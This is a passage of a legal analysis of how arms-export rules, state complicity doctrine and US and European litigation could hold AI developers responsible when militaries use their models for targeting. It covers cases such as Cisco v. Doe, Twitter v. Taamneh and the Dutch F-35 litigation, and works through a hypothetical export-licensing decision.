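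Several major suppliers are outside the treaty. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Trump announced in 2019 that it never would. Russia did not sign, and Israel signed without ratifying. China joined in 2020, and France, Germany and Britain are also members. Most of the AI companies in the documented cases are American, so the treaty does not bind the government that regulates them.

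### Software, weights and cloud access

None of the treaty's eight categories includes software. A guidance program might count as a component if a company exported it with the parts of a missile, but a model that ranks buildings for an officer to approve does not help anyone assemble a weapon. The treaty encourages states to apply its rules to items beyond those listed, and many do.

The EU's military list includes software specially designed for military use in command and intelligence systems, and the Common Position covers software sent electronically. A European company would therefore need a licence to export a custom targeting tool, and officials would have to apply the clear-risk test. A general language model is not specially designed for military use, but one that a developer adapts to rank targets comes closer to meeting that definition.

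A separate 2021 EU regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. A 2025 update added quantum technology and advanced computing chips to its long list of controlled items, but did not add model weights. EU states must also apply the clear-risk test to listed items going to a foreign army. Officials can require a licence for some unlisted items too, including surveillance tools that the buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must tell the authorities. The surveillance provision covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it does not reach ordinary cloud storage, even in a case like Unit 8200's, where the use seems to be the kind it targets.

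The United States divides export licensing between two departments. The State Department licenses military items, including software directly related to the weapons and systems on its list. It also licenses "defence services", such as training a foreign army to use those items, so a company may need a licence for its engineers to help foreign officers run a targeting system, as well as for the software itself.

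The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items. In January 2025, under President Biden, it issued the first American control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for firms from close allies. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published one. On 13 May, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

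The rule was meant to keep powerful models away from rivals such as China, not to stop friendly armies from misusing them. Other Commerce Department rules restrict American support for the military intelligence services of countries including China and Russia. The department can also order a particular company to apply for a licence without publishing a general rule. These measures give little protection to civilians being bombed by an American ally.

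European and American export rules generally exempt software that anyone may freely obtain, so they mostly don't cover published weights. A foreign customer that downloads a model has received an export, but EU countries have differed over whether cloud access counts as one, since a customer that sends prompts to a model on a European server receives only the answers. The US Commerce Department has long treated running software for a customer on the provider's own computers as a service, not an export of the software.

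These distinctions can produce odd results. In February 2024 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop exports of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel. The order did not affect Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, which meanwhile held the recordings that Unit 8200 reportedly used to plan airstrikes.

The largest gap in arms-transfer law is domestic sales, which it barely regulates. When Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon, an American company was selling to its own government. So if Claude contributed to unlawful strikes in Iran, no export licence would have been needed at any stage, even if the United States had joined the treaty.

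### When a state shares responsibility

A state can be complicit in another state's wrongs. The standard rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if the helping state knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

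Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make a state responsible under Article 16. The text mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helping state must *intend* its aid to facilitate the wrong. Some lawyers treat a state as intending any result it knows is virtually certain, which is similar to how the dispute over the purpose standard in criminal law is sometimes resolved. If a state had to want the violation, Article 16 would hardly ever apply to arms exports, since governments sell weapons to support allies or earn money.

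Article 16 is broader than criminal complicity in that it can apply when the state receiving help has broken international law, even if none of its officers has committed a crime. Suppose an ally licensed the software behind a strike like the one in Minab, knowing that the air force would bomb from old records without checking them. The ally might share responsibility for the failure to take precautions, even if no officer had committed a war crime in which the software company could be complicit.

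The Geneva Conventions contain a wider duty. Article 1, which all four share, requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The ICJ interprets this as requiring states to act even if they are not party to a conflict. The United States denies that the article creates a legal duty to influence other countries' behaviour. Germany accepts that suppliers have obligations, but told the ICJ in 2024 that these require a proper risk assessment before each export, not an end to all military support.

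A state breaches this duty if it fails to do what it reasonably could, even if it is not complicit in anything. The same is true of the duty to prevent genocide, which begins when a state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. Ignorance therefore protects governments less under these rules than under Article 16.

### What courts did about exports to Israel

The war in Gaza led to three important cases on these rules. Each dealt with a supplier whose goods became part of a larger military system, though none concerned AI.

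The Netherlands hosts a warehouse that sends American-owned F-35 parts to several air forces, including Israel's. A permanent licence from 2016 covered every delivery. After the war began in October 2023, the Dutch trade minister reviewed the licence and let the exports to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum challenged the decision in court and lost at first, but in February 2024 the appeals court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the exports to Israel to stop.

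The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that order on 3 October. It held that judges must show great restraint on security and foreign policy, so the appeals court should have told the minister to reconsider the licence instead of assessing the risk itself. But it held that a minister who finds a clear risk may no longer allow the exports, and gave the government six weeks to review the licence using that test. In *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025) predicted that the ban would survive in practice.

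They were right, at least at first. In November 2025 the government kept Israel excluded from the licence because it decided that a month-old ceasefire was too recent to judge. The Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026) records that it kept the exclusion again in mid-May 2026 and promised another review within six months. According to the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), however, the review did not cover parts that go from the Netherlands to other countries, and some of those parts could still end up in Israeli jets despite the exclusion.

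The Supreme Court also read the treaty and the Common Position as only *encouraging* states to reassess a licence when new information appears. Ministers can therefore leave a licence in place without reassessing it, and they have an incentive to do so, because if they reassess they must apply the clear-risk test and may have to stop the exports. The court's independent adviser had concluded that states must reassess. His view seems better suited to permanent licences, since the original decision may have been made many years before the war.

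In September 2024, the British government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law there (UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025)). But it exempted F-35 parts that British companies send to an international pool. Ministers argued that withholding these parts from Israel would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and so endanger international security.

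Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption and lost in the High Court in June 2025. Its case ended on 12 November, when three Court of Appeal judges refused it permission to appeal (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025). The judges held that whether the exemption is compatible with international humanitarian law was not a question for the courts, which leaves that question to ministers and Parliament. GLAN, a legal campaign group, stresses that the judges made no finding that the exemption is compatible.

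An AI developer would find it hard to use the British government's argument. It may be difficult to exclude one air force from a shared pool of spare parts, but a company that hosts a model can cut off a single customer, or even a single unit, as Microsoft did.

The third case could decide more about complicity between states. Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ in March 2024, accusing it of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza and of aiding that genocide by supplying military equipment. In *Lack of plausibility*, her plea for Germany, Peters (2024) pointed out that nobody had ever asked the court for emergency measures against a state accused of complicity. The judges rejected Nicaragua's request for such measures by 15 votes to one, but also refused to dismiss the case.

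In *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), the International Court of Justice noted Germany's evidence that the value of new licences fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany also said that 98 percent of licences since the war began were for "other military equipment", which includes helmets and communications equipment, and not for "war weapons". Price and category would be poor measures for AI, because they would make targeting software look harmless next to a tank even though it could contribute to far more strikes.

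Germany suspended some exports for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them. In September 2026 it asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that Nicaragua had not taken the proper steps before suing and that the court lacked jurisdiction over much of the claim. *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that a ruling on those objections was due later in the year. *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (Law for Palestine, 2026) gave the expected date as before February 2027.

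One of Germany's objections could block many cases about complicity. Under the principle from its 1954 Monetary Gold judgment, the ICJ will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case. Israel is not a party, and Germany argues that the judges cannot find Germany complicit without first finding that Israel broke the law. Nicaragua answers that the case is about Germany's own duties. That answer is stronger for the duty to prevent violations, which depends on the risk Germany knew about, than for complicity, which requires that Israel actually broke the law.

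### A licensing officer considers a targeting model

Suppose an official named Ruiz works in the export office of an EU country. A local company wants to sell a foreign air force a model that ranks buildings as targets. UN investigators have examined 200 of the air force's strikes and concluded that in eight of them, officers knowingly bombed family homes for no military purpose. The air force punished nobody. Analysts picked those homes by hand, and the model would do part of their work. The air force expects to use the model for 500 strikes a year.

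Ruiz first has to decide whether the rules apply. The treaty does not list the model, but her government applies the treaty's tests to everything on the country's military list, which includes the model.

She then turns to Article 6. There is no arms embargo, so she considers what her government knows about future crimes. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stricter controls, advises officials in its guidance on the treaty to gather all information reasonably available to the state as a whole. Ruiz therefore asks the embassy, the intelligence services and the foreign ministry's lawyers, and reads the UN reports herself. If she finds an order to bomb the homes of low-ranking fighters while their families are there, and the air force plans to use the model to locate those homes, she must refuse the sale, even if the company offers training or a better interface.

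Suppose Ruiz finds no such order. Eight unlawful strikes out of 200 is a rate of 4 percent, but the investigators probably chose suspicious strikes to examine, so she assumes the true rate is 2 percent. The company offers to block targets on a list of protected sites, log every approval and suspend the service if the air force will not investigate suspicious strikes. She guesses these measures would halve the rate again, to 1 percent, which would still mean about five unlawful strikes a year.

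| Test | What Ruiz must decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, strict reading | Does the government actually know that the air force would use the model for war crimes? | No ban |
| Article 6, Swiss reading | Does reliable information give substantial grounds to believe that it would? | Arguably a ban |
| Article 7, as a balance | Do the dangers outweigh the benefits to peace and security? | Depends on the war |
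| Article 7, Swiss reading | Is a serious violation more likely than not, even with the precautions? | Refuse |
| EU Common Position | Is there a clear risk that the air force might use the model for serious violations? | Refuse |

The percentages are invented, and a real official would seldom have such neat figures. The example shows why a targeting model is harder to approve than many weapons. An air force would use the model in every strike, whereas it may store a missile for years and never fire it. With such frequent use, even a low rate of abuse makes some abuse almost certain. This also makes it harder to distinguish the risk in Article 7 from the knowledge in Article 6.

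The result depends heavily on the eight strikes. If they had been honest mistakes, Ruiz would have less evidence of war crimes, though careless killing can also violate the right to life under human rights law, which Article 7 covers. She could then reasonably approve the sale if the company's precautions addressed the cause of the mistakes. Whatever she decides, she could still license a tool that only warns the air force's bases of incoming missiles.

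### What a developer could copy

A developer could ask itself the same questions before it sells to any army, including its own country's. It would first refuse any sale that it knows would assist atrocities. It would then assess the remaining risks, counting only precautions it can check, and write down its reasons. A company that has recorded why it trusted a customer will find it harder to ignore evidence that its trust was misplaced.

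A developer should also go beyond the treaty by reviewing each sale at fixed intervals and whenever a war begins. States may hesitate to do this because their allies plan their defences around long-term supplies, but a developer's contracts come up for renewal anyway.

Updates are one reason the analogy with weapons is imperfect. Licensing depends on officials being able to know what a product does when it leaves the country. A model that only summarised reports in January may rank targets well in June, because the developer has improved it or the customer has connected it to new data. Officials who approved the January version would therefore know little about the risks of the June version. However, a developer that hosts its model can reverse a bad decision within hours, while a government that has already exported shells can only refuse to send more.

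Another difficulty is that model weights are a file that can be copied. Officials can count missiles, inspect a warehouse and ask a buyer to promise not to resell them, but a customer who passes a copy of the weights to another unit still has the original. The Dutch authorities had trouble tracking even aircraft parts through other countries. A developer that supplies a copy on a closed network has to assess everyone who might plausibly obtain it, not only the unit that signed the contract.

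The list-based approach also doesn't fit general models very well. An official who sees an application for artillery shells knows roughly what the buyer will do with them, but learns almost nothing from an application for a language model until the buyer explains which unit will use it and for what. If governments put every capable model on a military list, hospitals and banks abroad would need licences for office software. Governments would do better to control military uses, such as ranking targets, whichever model performs them. The EU's rule on surveillance tools already takes intended use into account, although it still covers only tools specially designed for surveillance.

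A company also lacks some of what makes government licensing credible. It has no embassies or spies, and it earns money from the sale it is assessing. Governments have conflicts of interest too, as the British exemption for F-35 parts suggests, but a court or parliament can sometimes make them explain their decisions. A developer could partly make up for these weaknesses by giving the decision to people whose pay does not depend on the contract, and by letting an outside reviewer with a security clearance see the file.

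### Does a licence protect the company?

An export licence protects a company from punishment for unlicensed export, but it does not authorise anyone to assist a war crime. Under a principle that the International Law Commission drew from the Nuremberg judgment, an act can be an international crime even if national law does not punish it, so assistance that a government has permitted can still be a crime under international law.

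A licence can still support an executive's claim that they honestly believed the sale was harmless, for instance if officials had assured them that the air force no longer bombed homes. It would not help Keller, the executive in the earlier example, because a liaison officer had told her about the bombing. Even if she told the officials and they approved the sale anyway, she would still know about the crimes when she supplied the model.

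A company that misleads officials may lose even the limited protection of a licence. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees of Heckler & Koch, a German arms manufacturer, over exports of assault rifles to Mexico. Officials had licensed the exports on the basis of false statements about which Mexican states would receive the rifles. A developer that described a targeting model as a tool for managing documents would run a similar risk.

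Prosecutors have found it difficult to hold people criminally responsible for exports that officials knowingly approved. After an airstrike killed a family in Yemen in 2016, rights groups filed a criminal complaint in Italy against managers of the bomb maker RWM Italia and licensing officials. A judge in Rome closed the case in 2023. According to the groups, the judge accepted that the exports had breached the Arms Trade Treaty but did not find the criminal intent the charge required.

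A licence application must describe the customer and the intended use, and a prosecutor can later quote that description against the company to show what its managers expected. A refusal or suspension in one country also puts suppliers elsewhere on notice. After Britain announced in September 2024 that it saw a clear risk in Gaza, executives in other countries could hardly claim that only activists had raised concerns.

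Many developers of general models need no export licence, either because their model is not on a control list or because their customer is their own government. They cannot treat the lack of a licence requirement as official approval, because no licensing officer has examined what the customer does.

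## Can victims take a developer to court?

A government that approved a sale has little reason to pursue the supplier, so victims may have to sue for damages themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court closed the main route by which foreign victims had sued companies in America over human rights abuses abroad in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026.

### Cisco v. Doe

The plaintiffs were practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. In 2011 they sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. They alleged that Cisco had designed and helped build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that identified Falun Gong members from their internet use and gathered information about their homes, finances and families. Officials then allegedly arrested and tortured the members, and threatened their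 relatives to make the members renounce their beliefs.

The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's chief executive had met China's president, that the company called Falun Gong members "viruses" in internal files and used Chinese brochures to promote its technology for the campaign against them, and that its engineers in California kept upgrading the system. A trial court dismissed the suit before anyone could test these claims. If they are true, Cisco came closer to sharing its customer's wrongful purpose than any AI company is known to have done in Gaza or Iran.

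The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate "the law of nations", but does not list those wrongs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had allowed judges to recognise new claims, very cautiously, for violations of clear and widely accepted international rules. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a suit against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture on a foreign state's authority.

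The Court held 6–3 that judges may no longer create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and 8–1 that the torture law does not cover people who only aid and abet torture.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned for the majority that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that judges should not do it if there is even one sound reason to defer. She thought such a reason always exists under the Alien Tort Statute, because these suits affect foreign policy. Even a suit against an American company usually requires a court to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities. She therefore called the class of new claims that *Sosa* had left open "a null set". This also rules out suits for aiding an atrocity, since they depend on a right to sue over the atrocity itself.

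In interpreting the torture law, Barrett noted that Congress names aiding and abetting when it wants a law to cover it. She also read the word "subjects" as requiring a causal link between the torturer and the victim, whereas a helper may be several steps away from the victim. Gardner separates killing from contributing to a killing in much the same way, but he uses the distinction to explain why helpers are responsible.

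Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute. In that part, she accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids all seven wrongs in the complaint, including torture and forced disappearance, and makes those who help commit them liable. Sotomayor argued that judges should weigh foreign policy case by case. She thought this suit would hardly have damaged relations with China, since Congress and the State Department had both already condemned its treatment of Falun Gong. She also did not expect a flood of cases, because foreigners had filed only about 300 suits in the statute's entire history up to 2022, and 52 had succeeded.

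Only Sotomayor would have let the torture claim proceed. In her view, a company that equips a torture chamber "subjects" the prisoners to torture in the ordinary sense of the word.

Her answer on foreign policy is persuasive in the case of China, but it would help victims of AI-assisted strikes less. The American government bombed Iran itself and has armed Israel, so a judge who weighed foreign policy case by case might still have dismissed a suit over either war.

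### What the ruling leaves open

*Cisco* ends suits under the Alien Tort Statute over torture, war crimes, genocide and other modern human rights violations, whether the defendant committed the wrong or only helped. It does not affect three claims that the English jurist William Blackstone described in the 18th century, or suits under other laws. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists several other laws that plaintiffs may now try.

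| Law | What people can still sue over | Use to a family bombed in its home |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute | Piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights, breaches of safe conduct | Almost none |
| Torture Victim Protection Act | Torture or unlawful killing on a foreign state's authority, by the individuals who did or ordered it | Might reach a foreign commander, but not a company |
| Anti-Terrorism Act | Terrorism that injures Americans | Very little, because it excludes acts of war |
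| Trafficking statute | Forced labour and trafficking | None |
| State law | Negligence, defective products, help with another's wrong | The most promising in America |
| Foreign law | Depends on the country | Possible where the company has a base |

EarthRights, which sues companies on behalf of victims, says the decision does not categorically bar corporate liability. Lawyers who advise companies agree. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Livshiz, Harkness and George, 2026) warns that the risk of litigation "migrates rather than disappears".

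Victims have still lost bargaining power. Few won at trial under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more settled, some for millions of dollars. The law firm White & Case suggests in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) that such payments may fall now that victims' claims are weaker.

The Falun Gong plaintiffs are still pursuing claims under state law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) reports that the two sides have filed briefs on whether those claims can continue in federal court. If they can, a jury could still hear the same allegations about the Golden Shield.

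### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Because of *Cisco*, three Iraqi men lost a verdict they had won. Suhail Al Shimari, Salah Al-Ejaili and Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e were prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003 and 2004, when the American contractor CACI supplied interrogators there. They sued CACI in 2008. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia found the company liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat them, and awarded each man $14 million. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict in March 2026.

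After *Cisco*, the men tried to save the verdict by comparing their case to piracy. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that CACI, like pirates, had committed acts of cruelty for profit, without a sovereign's authority and outside any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction. CACI (2026) replied in its brief that resembling a pirate is not the same as being one. On 28 August, the Fourth Circuit sided with CACI in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), withdrawing its March opinion and ordering the trial court to dismiss the case.

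On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026). Their chances look poor because the majority in *Cisco* wrote "this far and no further" about the three historic claims.

The men lost in the Fourth Circuit because they no longer had a right to sue under that statute. The court did not find that the jury had misjudged what CACI did. The dismissal does not formally prevent the men from suing on another basis, but time limits would probably block most claims more than twenty years after the abuse.

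### When selling a product counts as helping

Under most states' laws, someone who sues a person or company for helping with a wrong must show that the helper knew of the wrong and gave substantial assistance. The leading case on this test is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, who killed a doctor during a break-in. She had never gone on a burglary, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods. The court held her liable for the killing because she knew she was part of a criminal business and violence was a foreseeable result of it.

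In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied that test to technology companies. A gunman from Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that they knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money and had done too little to remove the group. All nine justices ruled for the companies. The Court held that a helper must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong, and found that the companies' relationship with Islamic State was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as with their billion other users.

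In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the justices, again unanimous, rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. Mexico could not point to particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and most of the guns went to lawful buyers. The Court held that a company that makes a legal product does not join in resellers' crimes by failing to police the resellers, even if it knows that some of them break the law.

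Both cases involved federal statutes, but the Court drew on the same common-law principles that states use, so judges would look to them in a suit against an AI developer. They favor a company that sells everyone the same model on the same terms. They also offer some protection to a provider that hosts its model, because in *Taamneh* the Court refused to treat merely failing to cut off a user as aiding and abetting.

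Neither decision protects every seller. In *Taamneh* the Court said that someone who provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells especially dangerous goods to terrorists, might be liable. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need and encouraged him to buy more. The company had no written agreement with him to break the law, but the quantities and the sales effort showed that it had joined in his illegal trade.

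A custom AI system could differ from a social network in every way that matters to this test. Keller, the executive in the earlier example, renewed a contract after learning that an air force used her company's model to select homes for unlawful bombing.

| Fact | Twitter | Gun manufacturers | Keller's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Same terms as for every user | Sales through independent distributors | Direct contract with the air force |
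| Product | General platform | Standard guns with many lawful buyers | Model that ranks this customer's targets |
| Knowledge | Islamic State uses the platform | Some dealers sell illegally | Commanders choose the homes from its list |
| Conduct after learning | Leaves many accounts open | Keeps supplying distributors | Assigns engineers to keep the model running |
| Result | Not liable | Not liable | A jury could find it liable |

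Real companies are harder to classify. Anthropic prepared custom models for national security customers, unlike a company that gives every user the same product. But Claude reached the people planning strikes through Palantir, an integrator that served as an intermediary, as distributors did for the gun manufacturers. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic knew of an unlawful strike before it happened.

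Families could avoid the question of complicity by suing for negligence or for a defective product. Such a claim would fit the Minab strike better than complicity, because the officers seem to have made a mistake. The families would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers in a country its customer was bombing. They would then have to show that a careful developer would have done something different, such as marking the old record clearly, and that the school would probably have survived as a result. In California they would normally have two years from the deaths to sue, until the end of February 2028. An American judge might decide that Iranian law applies.

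### The defences of military suppliers

A supplier to the American military has some defences that other companies lack. The oldest comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the Pentagon had ordered. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

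This government-contractor defence doesn't usually cover a stock product, or a feature the government didn't specify. An AI developer therefore has to be careful how it describes its model. If it says it sells everyone the same assistant, it strengthens its position under *Taamneh* but weakens its claim to have followed the Pentagon's design. If it says the Pentagon specified the system in detail, it admits to a much closer relationship with the customer.

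Amodei's warning about Claude's reliability may hurt Anthropic as evidence that it foresaw harm, but it would count in the company's favour under the *Boyle* condition about warnings. If the Pentagon had ordered a developer to remove a safeguard, the developer could also argue that the government directed what the victims complain of. Microsoft could hardly use this defence for its services to Unit 8200, because the defence rests on the American government's interests as a buyer.

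Suppliers have also argued that nobody may sue them over combat. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, passengers' families sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's combat system, which tracks aircraft and displays them to the crew. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed the suit. Congress had kept the government immune from claims over combat, and the judges extended that policy to its suppliers. They reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military directs force against. The decision is the closest American precedent for a suit by the Minab families, and it would count against them.

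The precedent became less secure in April 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, had his skull fractured by a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. Army investigators found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, had let him sign out tools that he didn't need for his job and used to make the bomb, and had lost track of him for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. The justices voted six to three to let Hencely's negligence suit go ahead. They held that contractors have no blanket immunity in a war zone, and that federal law displaces a claim only if the claim challenges a decision the military itself made.

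*Hencely* would help a family whose complaint is about the company's own conduct. If a contract required a targeting tool to flag any record more than two years old, and the developer never built that feature, the developer could not say that it was following orders. But Hencely was suing over an attack that the military wanted to prevent, whereas families in Iran would be suing over a strike that the military ordered. The developer would answer that the families are really complaining about the choice of target, which the military made.

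Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, worried that such trials would let companies demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their decisions. Under the state secrets privilege, however, the government can already intervene in a suit between private parties and withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 1991 an appeals court dismissed a claim against the makers of an anti-missile gun that had failed to protect the American frigate *Stark*, because nobody could judge the weapon without secret information about how it worked and when the crew was allowed to fire.

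The state secrets privilege has also defeated a suit about complicity. Five men alleged that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights on which the CIA sent them abroad to be tortured. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five, although newspapers had already published much of the story. The majority thought any trial would risk exposing secrets, whatever evidence the men could produce.

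Judges may also refuse to decide what they call political questions, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar on this ground. The Israeli army had used the company's bulldozers to demolish Palestinian homes, and one had killed Rachel Corrie, an American protester. The United States had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought that ruling against Caterpillar would mean condemning American foreign policy. In 2017 another appeals court refused to review an American drone strike in Yemen for similar reasons.

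A developer that sold its services to Israel without American funding would have a weaker argument for dismissal under the political question doctrine than Caterpillar had. The doctrine is a serious obstacle to a suit over a strike that the American military itself ordered, particularly if the court would have to decide whether the officers chose the target properly.

### Complaints in Europe

By early December 2026, no court had given judgment in a suit against an AI company over strikes in Gaza or Iran. Legal groups have instead sent warning letters, which do not start a case but can help prepare one. After the notice to Microsoft in December 2025, they sent a similar letter to Google's executives in May 2026. The letter, Abolitionist Law Center's *Google LLC Provided With Notice Of Legal Exposure* (2026), alleges that Google's cloud storage, facial recognition and AI have aided Israel's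 violations of international law.

Europe has fewer of these obstacles. Victims can generally sue a company based in the European Union in its home country, where judges often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. A 2017 French law also requires very large companies to plan how to prevent serious human rights abuses connected with their business, and lets victims claim damages for harm that proper planning would have avoided.

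In some countries victims can also trigger a criminal investigation. In 2011 two human rights groups filed a complaint in Paris about Amesys, a French company that had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. It took ten years for judges to place the company's executives under formal investigation for complicity in torture. The case resembles the allegations against Cisco, and French judges could pursue it without a special statute for foreigners.

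The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, has tried using data-protection law against Microsoft. The company has its European headquarters in Ireland, so in December 2025 the ICCL complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the recordings of Palestinians' calls. As O'Carroll (2025) reported in *Irish authorities asked to investigate Microsoft over alleged unlawful data processing*, the group alleges that Microsoft unlawfully processed personal data and so "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide".

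European data-protection law protects people regardless of nationality, and the ICCL would have to prove only that the processing was unlawful, not that a recording led to anyone's death. The commission can demand documents from Microsoft, order it to stop processing data and fine it up to four percent of its worldwide turnover. Palestinians whose data was on the servers could also claim compensation in court.

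The main difficulty is that the Israeli military decided what to record and why, while Microsoft stored the data on its behalf. A company in that role is legally a processor and has fewer duties than its customer. The ICCL would have to show that Microsoft broke its own duties or helped the military break the law. A finding against Microsoft would concern privacy and would not establish that the company was complicit in a killing.

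Victims can also complain under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which about fifty governments support, including those of the United States and Israel. Each government has a contact point that considers complaints and offers mediation. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain, without having to prove a crime. Since 2023, the guidelines have covered how companies sell and license technology. But a contact point cannot award damages, and the American one does not decide whether a company broke the guidelines.

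In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma, a British company, had supplied Bahrain with spyware that the authorities used against activists. Two years later the contact point found that Gamma had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence. But the contact point could not establish that the authorities had used Gamma's product against the activists, partly because the company would not disclose its customers.

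### Proving what the model did

Gamma's accusers had at least found traces of spyware on the activists' computers, but a family whose house has been bombed has no comparable evidence. To connect a developer to the strike, they would need to know whether its model processed data about the house, what it produced, whether the officer relied on that output, and what the company knew at the time. The military holds most of this information and usually classifies it.

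American procedure makes this harder, because plaintiffs must set out plausible facts before a judge lets them demand the defendant's documents. The Falun Gong plaintiffs could cite Cisco's brochures and internal files. Families suing a developer whose model runs on a closed network might have only press reports and the company's advertising.

Statistics can help with part of the claim. If an army used a targeting system in 95 percent of its strikes, a family could argue that it was probably used in the strike on their house. A civil court only needs to find that a fact is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. But the figure would not show whether the system recommended the house as a target or only displayed it on a map. It also would not show which company's model was involved if the system ran models from several companies.

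California's courts relaxed the rules for a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer because their mothers took a hormone during pregnancy, but the women could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. AI suppliers would object that the pills were all alike, while their models may have done very different jobs, such as ranking targets or correcting spelling.

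Victims do not always have to identify the person who hurt them. CACI complained that the three Iraqi men had never named the soldiers who abused them, but the jury found the company liable for joining a conspiracy. However, the men could describe in court what happened to them in the prison, while a survivor of an airstrike may have seen only the explosion.

Secrecy can protect a developer even when the missing evidence would have helped it. American judges may dismiss a case if the state secrets privilege prevents the defendant from presenting a valid defence, because a trial without that evidence would be unfair to the defendant. So if Anthropic needed classified logs to show that Claude had played no part in a strike, the victims' families might lose without anyone learning whether that was true.

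Victims can still seek evidence from the developer, whose contracts, emails, support tickets and safety tests may show what its managers knew even if the strike records are secret. Under American law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, so notice letters like those to Microsoft and Google may trigger this duty even if no suit follows for years. Another American law lets people involved in a foreign case ask a federal court to order a company in the United States to hand over evidence. A family suing in Europe could use it to obtain a developer's records from California.

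Moving data can make legal action harder. The ICCL alleges that moving intercepted calls from European servers to Israel obscured evidence of illegal processing before European authorities could investigate.

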